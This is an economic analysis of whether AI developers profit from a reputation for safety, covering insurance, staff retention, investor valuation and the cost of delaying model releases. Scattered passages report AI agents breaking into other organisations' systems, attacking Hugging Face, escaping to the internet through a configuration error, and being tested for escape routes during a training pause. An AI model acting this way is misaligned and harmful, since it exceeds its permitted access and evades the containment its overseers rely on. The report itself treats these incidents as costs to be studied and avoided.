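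These rates are only illustrative, but with them the firm would lose the whole benefit if the developer charged 1% more. If every customer paid that extra 1% for a model that would have sold for twelve months, the added income would make up for a delay of less than four days.

The saving matters more to firms that buy a lot of cover and spend little on AI. A firm that bought the same $10 million of cover but spent only $500,000 on the model would save 10% of its bill. An insurer could have a much larger effect by refusing to cover a careless developer. Trout says developers can hardly do business with large companies without general liability and cyber insurance, so a developer that lost those policies could lose those customers too.

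### Insurance after the summer break-ins

Insurers had begun to pull back from covering AI before OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. Verisk's exclusions were already available, and insurers had made the 2,369 filings by about the time the break-ins became public.

In October 2026, Verisk said it was considering further optional exclusions, including one for agentic AI. That month Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers calling AI exclusions a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. In November, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reported that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, believed insurers were still removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it.

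There are no reports that insurers raised prices specifically for users of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. If insurers excluded all AI agents from coverage, the consequences would spread across the industry, much as Klein and Leffler predicted for cases where buyers cannot tell which firm is at fault.

A developer's own conduct may matter more when it buys directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives from personal liability. Aon says underwriters of this insurance are paying closer attention to board oversight, public disclosures and model testing, according to TechInformed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that such insurance could strengthen a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls. If staff reported a safety problem under the agreement, an insurer could sometimes use the report to deny executives cover. That might push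 executives to fix problems, but it would also give them a reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

### Catastrophes too large to insure

Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also called the AI insurance market "nascent and evolving" and warned that it might be unable to insure some liabilities at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

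Trout estimates that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. An AIUC report puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. An insurer that had sold $20 billion of cover would have a strong reason to reward precautions that made such a disaster less likely, but no reason to reward a precaution that only reduced the damage from $100 billion to $30 billion, because it would pay $20 billion either way. Existing policies also exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so some of the worst cases would not be covered.

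Developers have therefore considered paying for large claims themselves. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks and was thinking of setting aside investors' money for the rest. Anthropic was using some of its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion settlement.

A developer that pays its own claims keeps everything it saves by being careful, so it avoids moral hazard. However, no insurer inspects it, and it has no premium to show outsiders how risky an insurer thinks it is. An insurer's discount would hardly affect a large developer's finances. Cutting the premium rate on OpenAI's $300 million of cover from 2% to 1.5% would save the company $1.5 million a year, or 0.003% of revenue at a run rate of $50 billion.

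### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers make their customers safer. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do much of a regulator's work, because they have to measure risks and decide which precautions are worth requiring. Supporters of this view point to insurers that audited customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout, the sceptics can point to insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

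Researchers disagree about how much insurance can help with AI safety. In a 2025 paper, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff used the history of cyber insurance to examine the limits of using liability and insurance to make AI safer. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is more hopeful. It argues that insurance can turn good safety techniques into industry standards, but warns that insurers may withdraw before this happens. The market in 2026 supports the sceptics more, because insurers that exclude AI claims have no reason to prevent them, and the specialists that do inspect AI systems offer little cover.

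Trout thinks insurance would add little to product safety, because customers already punish a developer whose product fails. Insurers could do the most good by helping to prevent catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers, because developers are racing for market share and their founders may be overconfident. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), argues that insurers can set prices despite the lack of past AI disasters. Nuclear insurers faced a similar problem and used models of how an accident could happen.

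Trout does not expect insurers to take on this role unless governments intervene. The 2025 paper proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a selfish reason to want them inspected. A careful developer could pay less for this cover than a careless one if the mutual's inspectors could tell them apart.

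## Whether researchers and investors favour careful developers

A developer's own researchers see much of what goes on inside the company, whereas an insurer sees only what the developer shows it. A reputation for care could help the company hire researchers, keep them longer or pay them less. It could also lead investors to pay more for the company's shares.

### Whether people accept less pay for work they believe in

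Economists expect people to accept lower pay for a job they like better. Comparing pay across employers is a poor way to test this, because the most attractive employers also hire the most able people, who can earn more anywhere. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by studying biologists who had several job offers at once.

Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist and found that companies offered lower pay if they let scientists pursue and publish their own research. Comparing pay across different scientists can hide this. Suppose a star biologist can earn $100,000 at a company that forbids publishing or $90,000 at one that allows it, and an average biologist can earn $80,000 or $72,000. If the star chooses to publish and the average biologist doesn't, the company that allows publishing pays more, even though both people would earn less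 there.

Publishing also helps a scientist's own career, so this is not evidence that people give up pay to protect strangers. Burbano (2016) tested something closer to this in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*. She recruited freelancers online for short jobs, without telling them they were in an experiment, and told only some of them about the employer's social responsibility. On Elance, where jobs typically paid hundreds of dollars, freelancers who got this message asked for 44% less. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where most jobs take minutes and pay under a dollar, the message made only a marginal difference on average, though the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded.

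That last result should interest AI developers, who compete for a small number of very able people. But a survey of the Mechanical Turk workers suggested that they took the message as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly, which even a selfish worker would want. The jobs were also tiny, and a freelancer who bids low for a few days' work gives up much less than a researcher who turns down millions, so the result is no reason to expect AI researchers to accept 44% less.

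Even a substantial saving on pay would be small compared with a leading developer's revenue. In PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, Rolfes (2026) estimated that Anthropic's share-based pay could cost between $500 million and $1.5 billion a quarter. A 10% saving would be worth $200 million to $600 million a year, or about one and a half to four and a half days of the company's 2026 revenue. The larger benefit would come from attracting better people, who build better models. Customers would then be paying for the models' capability, even if the developer's caution had attracted the people who built them.

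### Where AI researchers work and how long they stay

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 technical staff at ten companies.

| Developer | Staff still there after two years | Technical staff hired for each one who left |
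|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

SignalFire's figures are from 2023 and 2024, and its figure for Meta covers the whole company. Zeki's figures are for 2025, except the one for DeepMind, which is for the third quarter of 2026. SignalFire (2026) gives no new retention rates for individual developers, but says the developers' organisations increasingly resemble those of big technology companies.

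SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. Differences in company size could explain part of this imbalance. If 1% of the engineers at each of two companies move to the other every year, a company with 3,000 engineers loses 30 to a company with 1,000 and gains 10, a ratio of three to one even though neither is the more attractive employer.

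Fast growth also raises the number of hires per departure. Zeki estimates that since 2022 technical staff have grown by 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% a year at OpenAI. If those rates held in 2025, about 7 people left Anthropic for every 100 it had at the start of the year, compared with about 21 at OpenAI. Anthropic therefore seems to retain staff better even after allowing for growth.

Neither set of figures shows why people stay. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's retention to the freedom it gives researchers, its culture and engineers' liking for Claude, and does not mention safety. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of cash offers from rivals, poor morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish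 research, which Stern's findings suggest scientists would dislike.

Of the technical staff who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta. The Future of Life Institute grades Meta much lower than Anthropic on safety, so a poor safety reputation evidently did not stop Meta from competing for the same people.

### Leike, Schulman and Meta's pay offers

Researchers' motives are clearer in individual cases. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to new products. He joined Anthropic within weeks. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment and hands-on technical work. Leike's move is a fairly clear case of a researcher leaving an employer he thought careless for one he thought more careful. Schulman's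 is less clear, because he said OpenAI had supported alignment research, and he left Anthropic about six months later.

Moves from OpenAI to Anthropic attract attention but account for relatively few of Anthropic's staff. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, lists Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks as Anthropic's main sources of recruits.

In summer 2025 Meta tried to recruit its rivals' leading researchers with very large pay offers. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match them, saying that this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He also said that employees were staying anyway. Turning down such an offer would be strong evidence that someone valued working at Anthropic, but Amodei had an obvious interest in saying that employees were staying.

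Those who stayed may also have expected their Anthropic shares to rise. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion by June. If the company issued no new shares in that time, a holding worth $1 million in February would have been worth about $2.5 million by June. Employees who leave also give up any unvested shares, which they have not yet worked long enough to keep.

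Rising share prices cannot explain all of Anthropic's advantage in keeping staff. It already kept more of its staff than OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, before most of this rise, and OpenAI's value was also climbing quickly then. Anthropic's stock-market listing should provide a better test. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that some employees could sell part of their holdings from the first day. If the shares were the main reason people stayed, more of them should leave as they become free to sell.

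### When researchers resign in public

People who join a developer because they think it is careful may leave, and say why, if they change their minds. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. His resignation suggests that money does not keep every researcher from leaving, but it brought unwelcome publicity to a company that promotes itself as safe.

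Such employees make a safety reputation more credible, because they would know if the developer skipped a weapons test. In the earlier calculation, if the risk that they speak out raises the yearly chance of discovery from 5% to 20%, the profit needed to keep a firm honest falls from 11.1% of revenue to 2.8%. A developer that fills its safety teams with people willing to resign therefore gives outsiders some protection against its own future carelessness.

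The protection is weaker if employees cannot speak freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and told them in its paperwork that they could lose vested equity if they refused. Outsiders may also misread a resignation, since a researcher may leave because the employer broke its own rules or because they believe nobody should be building such systems at all. A developer that never hired anyone with strong views on safety would avoid both kinds of resignation.

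Leike's criticism apparently did little to stop OpenAI from recruiting. In the year after he left, the company hired 5.7 technical staff for each one who left.

### Why investors might pay for caution

Investors have a stronger selfish reason than most customers to want a developer to avoid a catastrophe, because one could destroy the company they own. A standard way to value a company is to divide its yearly cash flow by r − g, where r is the return investors require and g is the rate at which the cash flow grows. Adding h, the yearly chance that a catastrophe wipes the company out, gives roughly:

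**value = cash flow / (r + h − g)**

Rolfes uses 12% for r and 3% for long-term growth. If h is 1%, the company is worth 10 times its yearly cash flow. Halving h to 0.5% raises that to about 10.5 times, an increase of 5%. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, the gain is nearly $80 billion, enough to pay for a lot of testing.

Shareholders would still have no financial reason to care about most of the harm to other people, since they can lose no more than they invested. They also have no reliable way to measure h, so halving it might not raise a developer's share price.

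Many shareholders do not choose companies individually either. Intropic, a firm that analyses stock-market indexes, estimated that by the end of the year index funds might buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). These funds own shares across the whole economy, so a catastrophe would hurt them whichever developer caused it. But they buy shares by a fixed formula, usually in proportion to a company's size, and would buy a careless company of the same size just as readily.

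### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it first proposed, and raised $81.3 billion. The underwriters later bought extra shares, which took the total to $93.5 billion. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, invested another $26 billion privately. These companies sell the kind of chips and computing power Anthropic needs, so they had a commercial reason to finance it whatever they thought of its caution.

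| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| 25 November, lowest point | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% |

Before trading began, prospective investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell by several hundred billion dollars for reasons unrelated to its caution. In early October they thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. They cut this to $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November.

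Investors and commentators explained the price in similar terms. Lukas Muehlbauer of IPOX, a research firm that follows new listings, said some buyers might fear missing a rare chance to own a leading AI company. Bill Gunderson, an investment adviser, called Anthropic a "one-trick pony" that needed to become profitable soon. When the shares closed below $83 for the first time, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* attributed the decline to doubts about AI spending and profits, and reported complaints about how the bankers had allocated the shares.

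Some coverage did mention safety. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* noted growing public scrutiny after the break-ins by AI agents, but did not list it among the main risks to the share price. It also reported investor orders worth more than $500 billion. Neither the break-ins nor the long list of warnings in Anthropic's prospectus had deterred enough buyers to endanger the sale.

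### What analysts said about safety and governance

No analyst appears to have published a separate value for Anthropic's safety reputation. Rolfes came closest with a scorecard, published before the listing, that rates AI companies out of 10 on five measures. Anthropic received 8.0 for governance, which makes up 20% of the overall score.

Rolfes used "governance" mainly to mean who would control Anthropic. Open questions included whether its founders would have extra voting power and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, would keep its role. Rolfes also described Anthropic's legal duty to its mission as part of a structural risk. Rules that might make a company put safety ahead of profit can therefore give investors a reason to pay less for its shares.

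Rolfes thought the governance score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once the prospectus answered these questions. In the same note, Rolfes divided each company's valuation by its overall score, which gives $117.7 billion a point for Anthropic. Taken literally, the difference between the top and bottom of that governance range would be worth about $71 billion. But investors were paying about $15 billion a point for Databricks, a data company, and $178 billion for OpenAI, so a point has no fixed price.

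Analysts who began covering the shares after the listing set target prices mostly on grounds other than safety. Baird chose $125 because it expected strong AI adoption and spending in 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*. Baird also said that Anthropic embodies the "deepest fears" about AI, but did not put a dollar value on those fears. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, an automated news item, lists targets of up to $300. These targets differ too widely to reveal a safety premium of a few per cent.

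David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the dangers in Anthropic's prospectus more seriously. He told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety, and called this "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences". He did not estimate how the issue should affect the share price.

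### Why one listing cannot isolate a safety premium

OpenAI and xAI are the nearest available comparisons to Anthropic, but they differ from it in too many other ways to show what a safety reputation adds to a company's value. According to Rolfes, investors in June 2026 valued Anthropic at 20.5 times its revenue run rate, OpenAI at between 26 and 34 times, and xAI at 78 times. xAI also had the worst safety grade of the three. Its multiple was high because it had little revenue and its owners were betting on what it might earn later, not because investors valued carelessness.

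By November, Anthropic's apparent premium over OpenAI had narrowed or reversed, depending on which report of OpenAI's revenue is right. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion near its offer price, or 22 times its third-quarter run rate. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is 25 times a reported run rate of $50 billion but 18 times a reported run rate of $70 billion.

Small changes in expected growth would also hide any premium. With Rolfes's figures, a trust premium that added 1% to Anthropic's cash flow forever would raise its value by 1%, as would raising expected long-term growth from 3% to 3.09% a year. Nobody can forecast growth that precisely. A listing price also combines rewards and penalties. Investors might have added $100 billion because customers trust Anthropic and subtracted $100 billion because its mission could limit profits, and the shares would still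 have sold for $83.

On 30 November Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety, and its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise added about $195 billion to its market value. This is reasonable evidence that the delay did not alarm investors, but poor evidence that they welcomed it, because other factors may have contributed to the rise. The shares had already risen 12% from their close on 24 November, AI companies in general were recovering, index funds were expected to buy, and Baird published its favourable first report the same day.

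CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* describes a six-session rally that continued to 3 December, so most days of the rally had no comparable safety announcement.

The event studies of air crashes and software flaws dealt with this problem by averaging across many events. For each event, researchers estimated how the company's shares normally moved with the market, then subtracted the expected move from the actual change on the day of the news. Anthropic had traded for only six days before it announced the delay, too few to estimate a normal pattern. If its shares typically move by about 8% a day for unrelated reasons, one day's reaction would have to exceed roughly 16% to stand out from chance, and detecting an average reaction of 2% would take about 64 events.

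Other developers' share prices are not yet much help in judging whether investors favour careful developers. OpenAI has not listed, xAI is only part of SpaceX, and Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising. A large enough shock can still move the shares, as in February 2023, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. But investors were worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, so the fall is better evidence of how they react to doubts about a developer's capability than about its carefulness.

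## What releasing later costs

Actual delays are better evidence than share prices, which show little about how much income a developer loses by releasing a model later. Since 2021, developers have held back, restricted or withdrawn several important models. Some of these delays were voluntary and others were forced, but only a voluntary delay can earn a developer a reputation for caution. A postponed release loses sales immediately, whereas a pause in training loses them months later, if at all, because the developer can keep selling its existing models.

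### Claude and LaMDA before ChatGPT

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022. It held the model back, partly to test it for longer and partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the product had an estimated 100 million users within two months. Anthropic opened Claude to business customers the following March.

Nobody can know what Anthropic would have earned from an earlier release. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, and Anthropic might not have had the computing power to serve millions of people. But by waiting, it probably gave up its best chance to become the company people associate with chatbots.

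Google unveiled a conversational model, LaMDA, even earlier, in May 2021, but let the public try it only in narrow demonstrations. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff in December 2022 that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers. Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay, since a chatbot that answered questions directly could also have reduced Google's income from search advertising. Google opened access to Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, in March 2023, 22 months after unveiling the model.

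Google lost researchers as well as users because of the delay. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of LaMDA's main developers, had wanted to release a chatbot and left to found Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology, in a deal that brought both men back. Caution can drive away researchers who want the public to use what they have built.

Google eventually nearly caught up. In November 2026, its Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on a general index of model ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 62 for OpenAI's best model and 65 for Anthropic's, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

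### The delays of 2026

| Delay | What it affected | Length | Who decided | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | General release | About two months, until Fable 5 | Anthropic | Its hacking ability |
| Claude Fable 5 | A model already on sale | 18 days | US government | A way around its safeguards |
| OpenAI, August | Some training | Two weeks | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face |
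| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI | A research model reached the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Cancelled; successor came in November | OpenAI | Results of safety tests |
| Anthropic's next base model | Start of training | More than a month | Anthropic | Risk of theft |

Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic had publicly judged too risky for general release, and compared the decision with OpenAI's initial refusal to publish GPT-2 in 2019. Selected organisations got access in April, but the public did not get a model of similar ability until 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the staff working on safeguards against cyberattacks in the month before that release.

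Anthropic grew quickly during the wait. Its run rate passed $47 billion in May, more than three times the February figure, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to coding and partly to Mythos, which had found more than 10,000 previously unknown security flaws. Holding the model back may therefore have been good publicity.

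Anthropic's revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale, so waiting may have cost it money. But the company already had more demand than it could serve that spring. Running Mythos for new customers would have taken chips away from existing ones, so Anthropic had less to lose by waiting than a developer with idle chips.

The US government's June 2026 export controls forced the withdrawal of Fable 5. Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The episode gives some idea of what a short absence from the market costs, but because the withdrawal was forced, it is no evidence of what customers pay for voluntary caution.

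That cost appears to have been small. Anthropic had expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. Its actual revenue was $11.56 billion and its operating profit was $974 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), even though Fable 5 was unavailable for most of the last three weeks of the quarter. Customers had used the model for only three days before it was withdrawn, so few could have come to depend on it, and they still had Opus 4.8. Withdrawing it after six months would have interrupted much more work.

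Fable 5 was slightly worse for some customers when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique that worried the government, and acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

OpenAI paused training twice after failures of its own, without a government order. In August it paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It restarted that training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the second pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its research systems and repaired the flaws they found.

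Outsiders cannot yet tell whether 11 days was long enough. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was more expensive, because OpenAI had planned to sell the model in October. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the cancelled release was due. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten OpenAI's existing flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on some coding tests, and Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on Artificial Analysis's index. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on that index when it went on sale.

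OpenAI seems to have lost customers because of the gap. Its share of businesses in Ramp's records grew by about a point in September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, but did not grow in October, when Anthropic gained about a point just after releasing Opus 5.5. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought in as many customers as its predecessor, OpenAI missed out on roughly a point of market share for about a month. But September's gain may have been unusually large, because GPT-6 Astra was a new generation and GPT-6.1 Astra would have been an update.

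OpenAI also had a better product to sell by November. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $4.00 per task on the index, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra, and scored five points higher. A developer that skips a release may recover some of what it loses when customers who waited buy the next one.

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The delay has not yet shown up in Anthropic's sales, but the model would have taken weeks or months to train anyway, so any lost revenue would come later.

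A training pause also costs money immediately if chips sit idle. Anthropic spent about $69 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, based on figures from Financial Express. Much of that spending continues during a pause, although a developer can avoid some of the waste by using the chips for other research or to serve customers.

### Whether it pays to be first

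A first-mover advantage is a benefit a company gains by entering a market before its rivals. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) traces it to three main sources. The company may gain a technological lead through experience or patents, it may acquire scarce assets before its rivals do, and its customers may find it difficult to switch to a later entrant.

Computing power is the most important scarce asset for AI developers, and a developer that earns money sooner can reserve chips sooner. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But Lieberman and Montgomery also found advantages in waiting. Followers can copy a pioneer's discoveries for less than the pioneer spent making them, see what customers want before investing, and use new technology that the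 pioneer is slow to adopt.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argued that earlier research had exaggerated the rewards of being first because it relied on surveys in which surviving companies described themselves as pioneers. They instead used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that the average pioneer held 10% of its market. Companies that led the market during its early growth had a failure rate of 8% and an average share of 28%, even though they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Pampers, for instance, arrived decades after Chux, another disposable nappy.

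These findings are only mildly reassuring for a cautious AI developer. ChatGPT was not the first chatbot, and it looks more like one of Golder and Tellis's early leaders, which usually kept a strong position. A developer may lose little by not releasing first, but it may lose a lot if it misses the period when most customers first choose a product.

Anthropic's later growth shows that a company can succeed despite even this loss. Its revenue run rate rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion that July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). By April 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, it had overtaken OpenAI in Ramp's count of business customers. It sold mainly to businesses and programmers, for whom ChatGPT's fame mattered less. But people study Anthropic because it succeeded, so drawing a general rule from this one late starter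 would repeat the mistake that Golder and Tellis found in earlier research.

Leads in model quality are also brief. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best model on its capabilities index kept that position for a median of about seven weeks. A developer that waits two months to release the best model could therefore miss its entire time in the lead. However, the rival that takes the lead will probably lose it within weeks too, so customers have less reason to switch permanently.

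### How easily customers switch

Customers who send work to AI models through software can switch models quickly. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that freely downloadable models processed more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of spending on the platform, so customers seem to have moved their cheaper work first.

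Rolfes thinks Anthropic's largest customers would find it harder to leave. He says a lead on tests of model quality fades within months, but companies have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software, and into their compliance rules. A slightly better model from a rival might not be worth the trouble of changing all that. Large customers are also using more of Anthropic's products. Among those spending at least $100,000 a year, the share using both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications rose from about 30% in late 2025 to more than 50% in the third quarter of 2026.

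Both accounts can be true if customers keep their current supplier for existing work but choose a supplier again for each new project. Many businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they could send a new project to either company without signing another contract. A developer that releases later would then lose mostly new work. Losing that work is still expensive in a market growing this fast, because this year's new work may provide most of next year's revenue.

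### The premium needed to pay for a delay

A simple formula gives the trust premium that would make up for a delay, as a share of one year's revenue. Here π stands for that premium, whereas in the earlier formula it stood for the profit from a reputation:

**π = s·u·m/12 + λ·m·T**

- s is the share of revenue that comes from recent models.
- u is the part of that share that older models would not have earned in their place.
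- m is the length of the delay in months.
- λ is the share of revenue that the developer loses to rivals for each month of delay.
- T is the number of years for which that revenue stays lost.

The first term is the income the developer loses while customers wait for the release. The second is the income it loses after the release because some of those customers have switched to competitors.

Anthropic earned more than 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's account of the prospectus, so s is 0.8. The other values are assumptions. Suppose customers would have spent three quarters of that money on older models anyway, so that u is 0.25, and that each month of delay sends 1% of revenue to rivals for two years. A one-month delay then costs 0.8 × 0.25/12, or 1.7% of a year's revenue, plus 0.01 × 2, or 2%. The developer needs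 a premium of 3.7% for one month of delay and 22% for six. If Anthropic's revenue for 2026 is about $50 billion, those premiums come to $1.8 billion and $11 billion.

| Assumptions | u | λ | T | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 0.25 | 1% | 2 years | 3.7% | 22% |
| Older models are nearly as good | 0.1 | 1% | 2 years | 2.7% | 16% |
| Older models are much worse | 0.5 | 1% | 2 years | 5.3% | 32% |
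| No customers leave | 0.25 | 0% | – | 1.7% | 10% |
| Customers return after six months | 0.25 | 1% | 6 months | 2.2% | 13% |
| More customers leave | 0.25 | 3% | 2 years | 7.7% | 46% |

The cost of releasing later depends heavily on whether customers leave and how soon they return. If those who leave stay away for two years, the second term exceeds the first whenever the developer loses more than about 0.8% of revenue for each month of delay. As in the racing model, caution costs a developer less when its rivals are far behind, because its customers have no better product to switch to.

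A developer can spread the cost of a delay over several years. Ignoring interest, it could pay for a single six-month delay with a premium of 22% for one year or 4.4% for five. Anthropic may have gained extra business customers, about 4% of its total, during its dispute with the Pentagon in March. If they spent as much as the others and stayed for a year, they would pay for roughly one month of delay.

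The formula also assumes that every recent model arrives late, as might happen after a long pause in training. Delaying a single model costs less. According to Ramp, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models in its first month. With s at 0.114, u still at 0.25 and no customers leaving, 18 days without it would cost about 0.14% of a year's revenue, or $70 million. If customers would have spent none of that money on older models, the loss would be nearly $300 million.

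For a fast-growing company, the formula may underestimate the cost of a delay because it treats revenue as steady. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, or about 14% a month. If delaying all its models by a month also delayed its revenue growth by a month, revenue would be about 12% lower than it would otherwise have been for as long as that growth rate continued. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since growth also depends on how quickly Anthropic can obtain chips and how quickly customers find new uses for the models it already sells.

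The savings from avoided incidents should be subtracted from the cost of releasing later. Suppose a month of testing reduces the chance of a serious incident from 4% to 1%, and such an incident would cost the developer half a year's revenue. The testing then saves 1.5% of a year's revenue on average, which lowers the premium needed in the main case from 3.7% to 2.2%.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how safety failures can cause delay. The attack on Hugging Face and the escape in September together led to more than three weeks of paused training, and OpenAI has told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If better containment would have prevented both incidents, spending a week or two on it beforehand could have been worthwhile even for a developer with no interest in its reputation.
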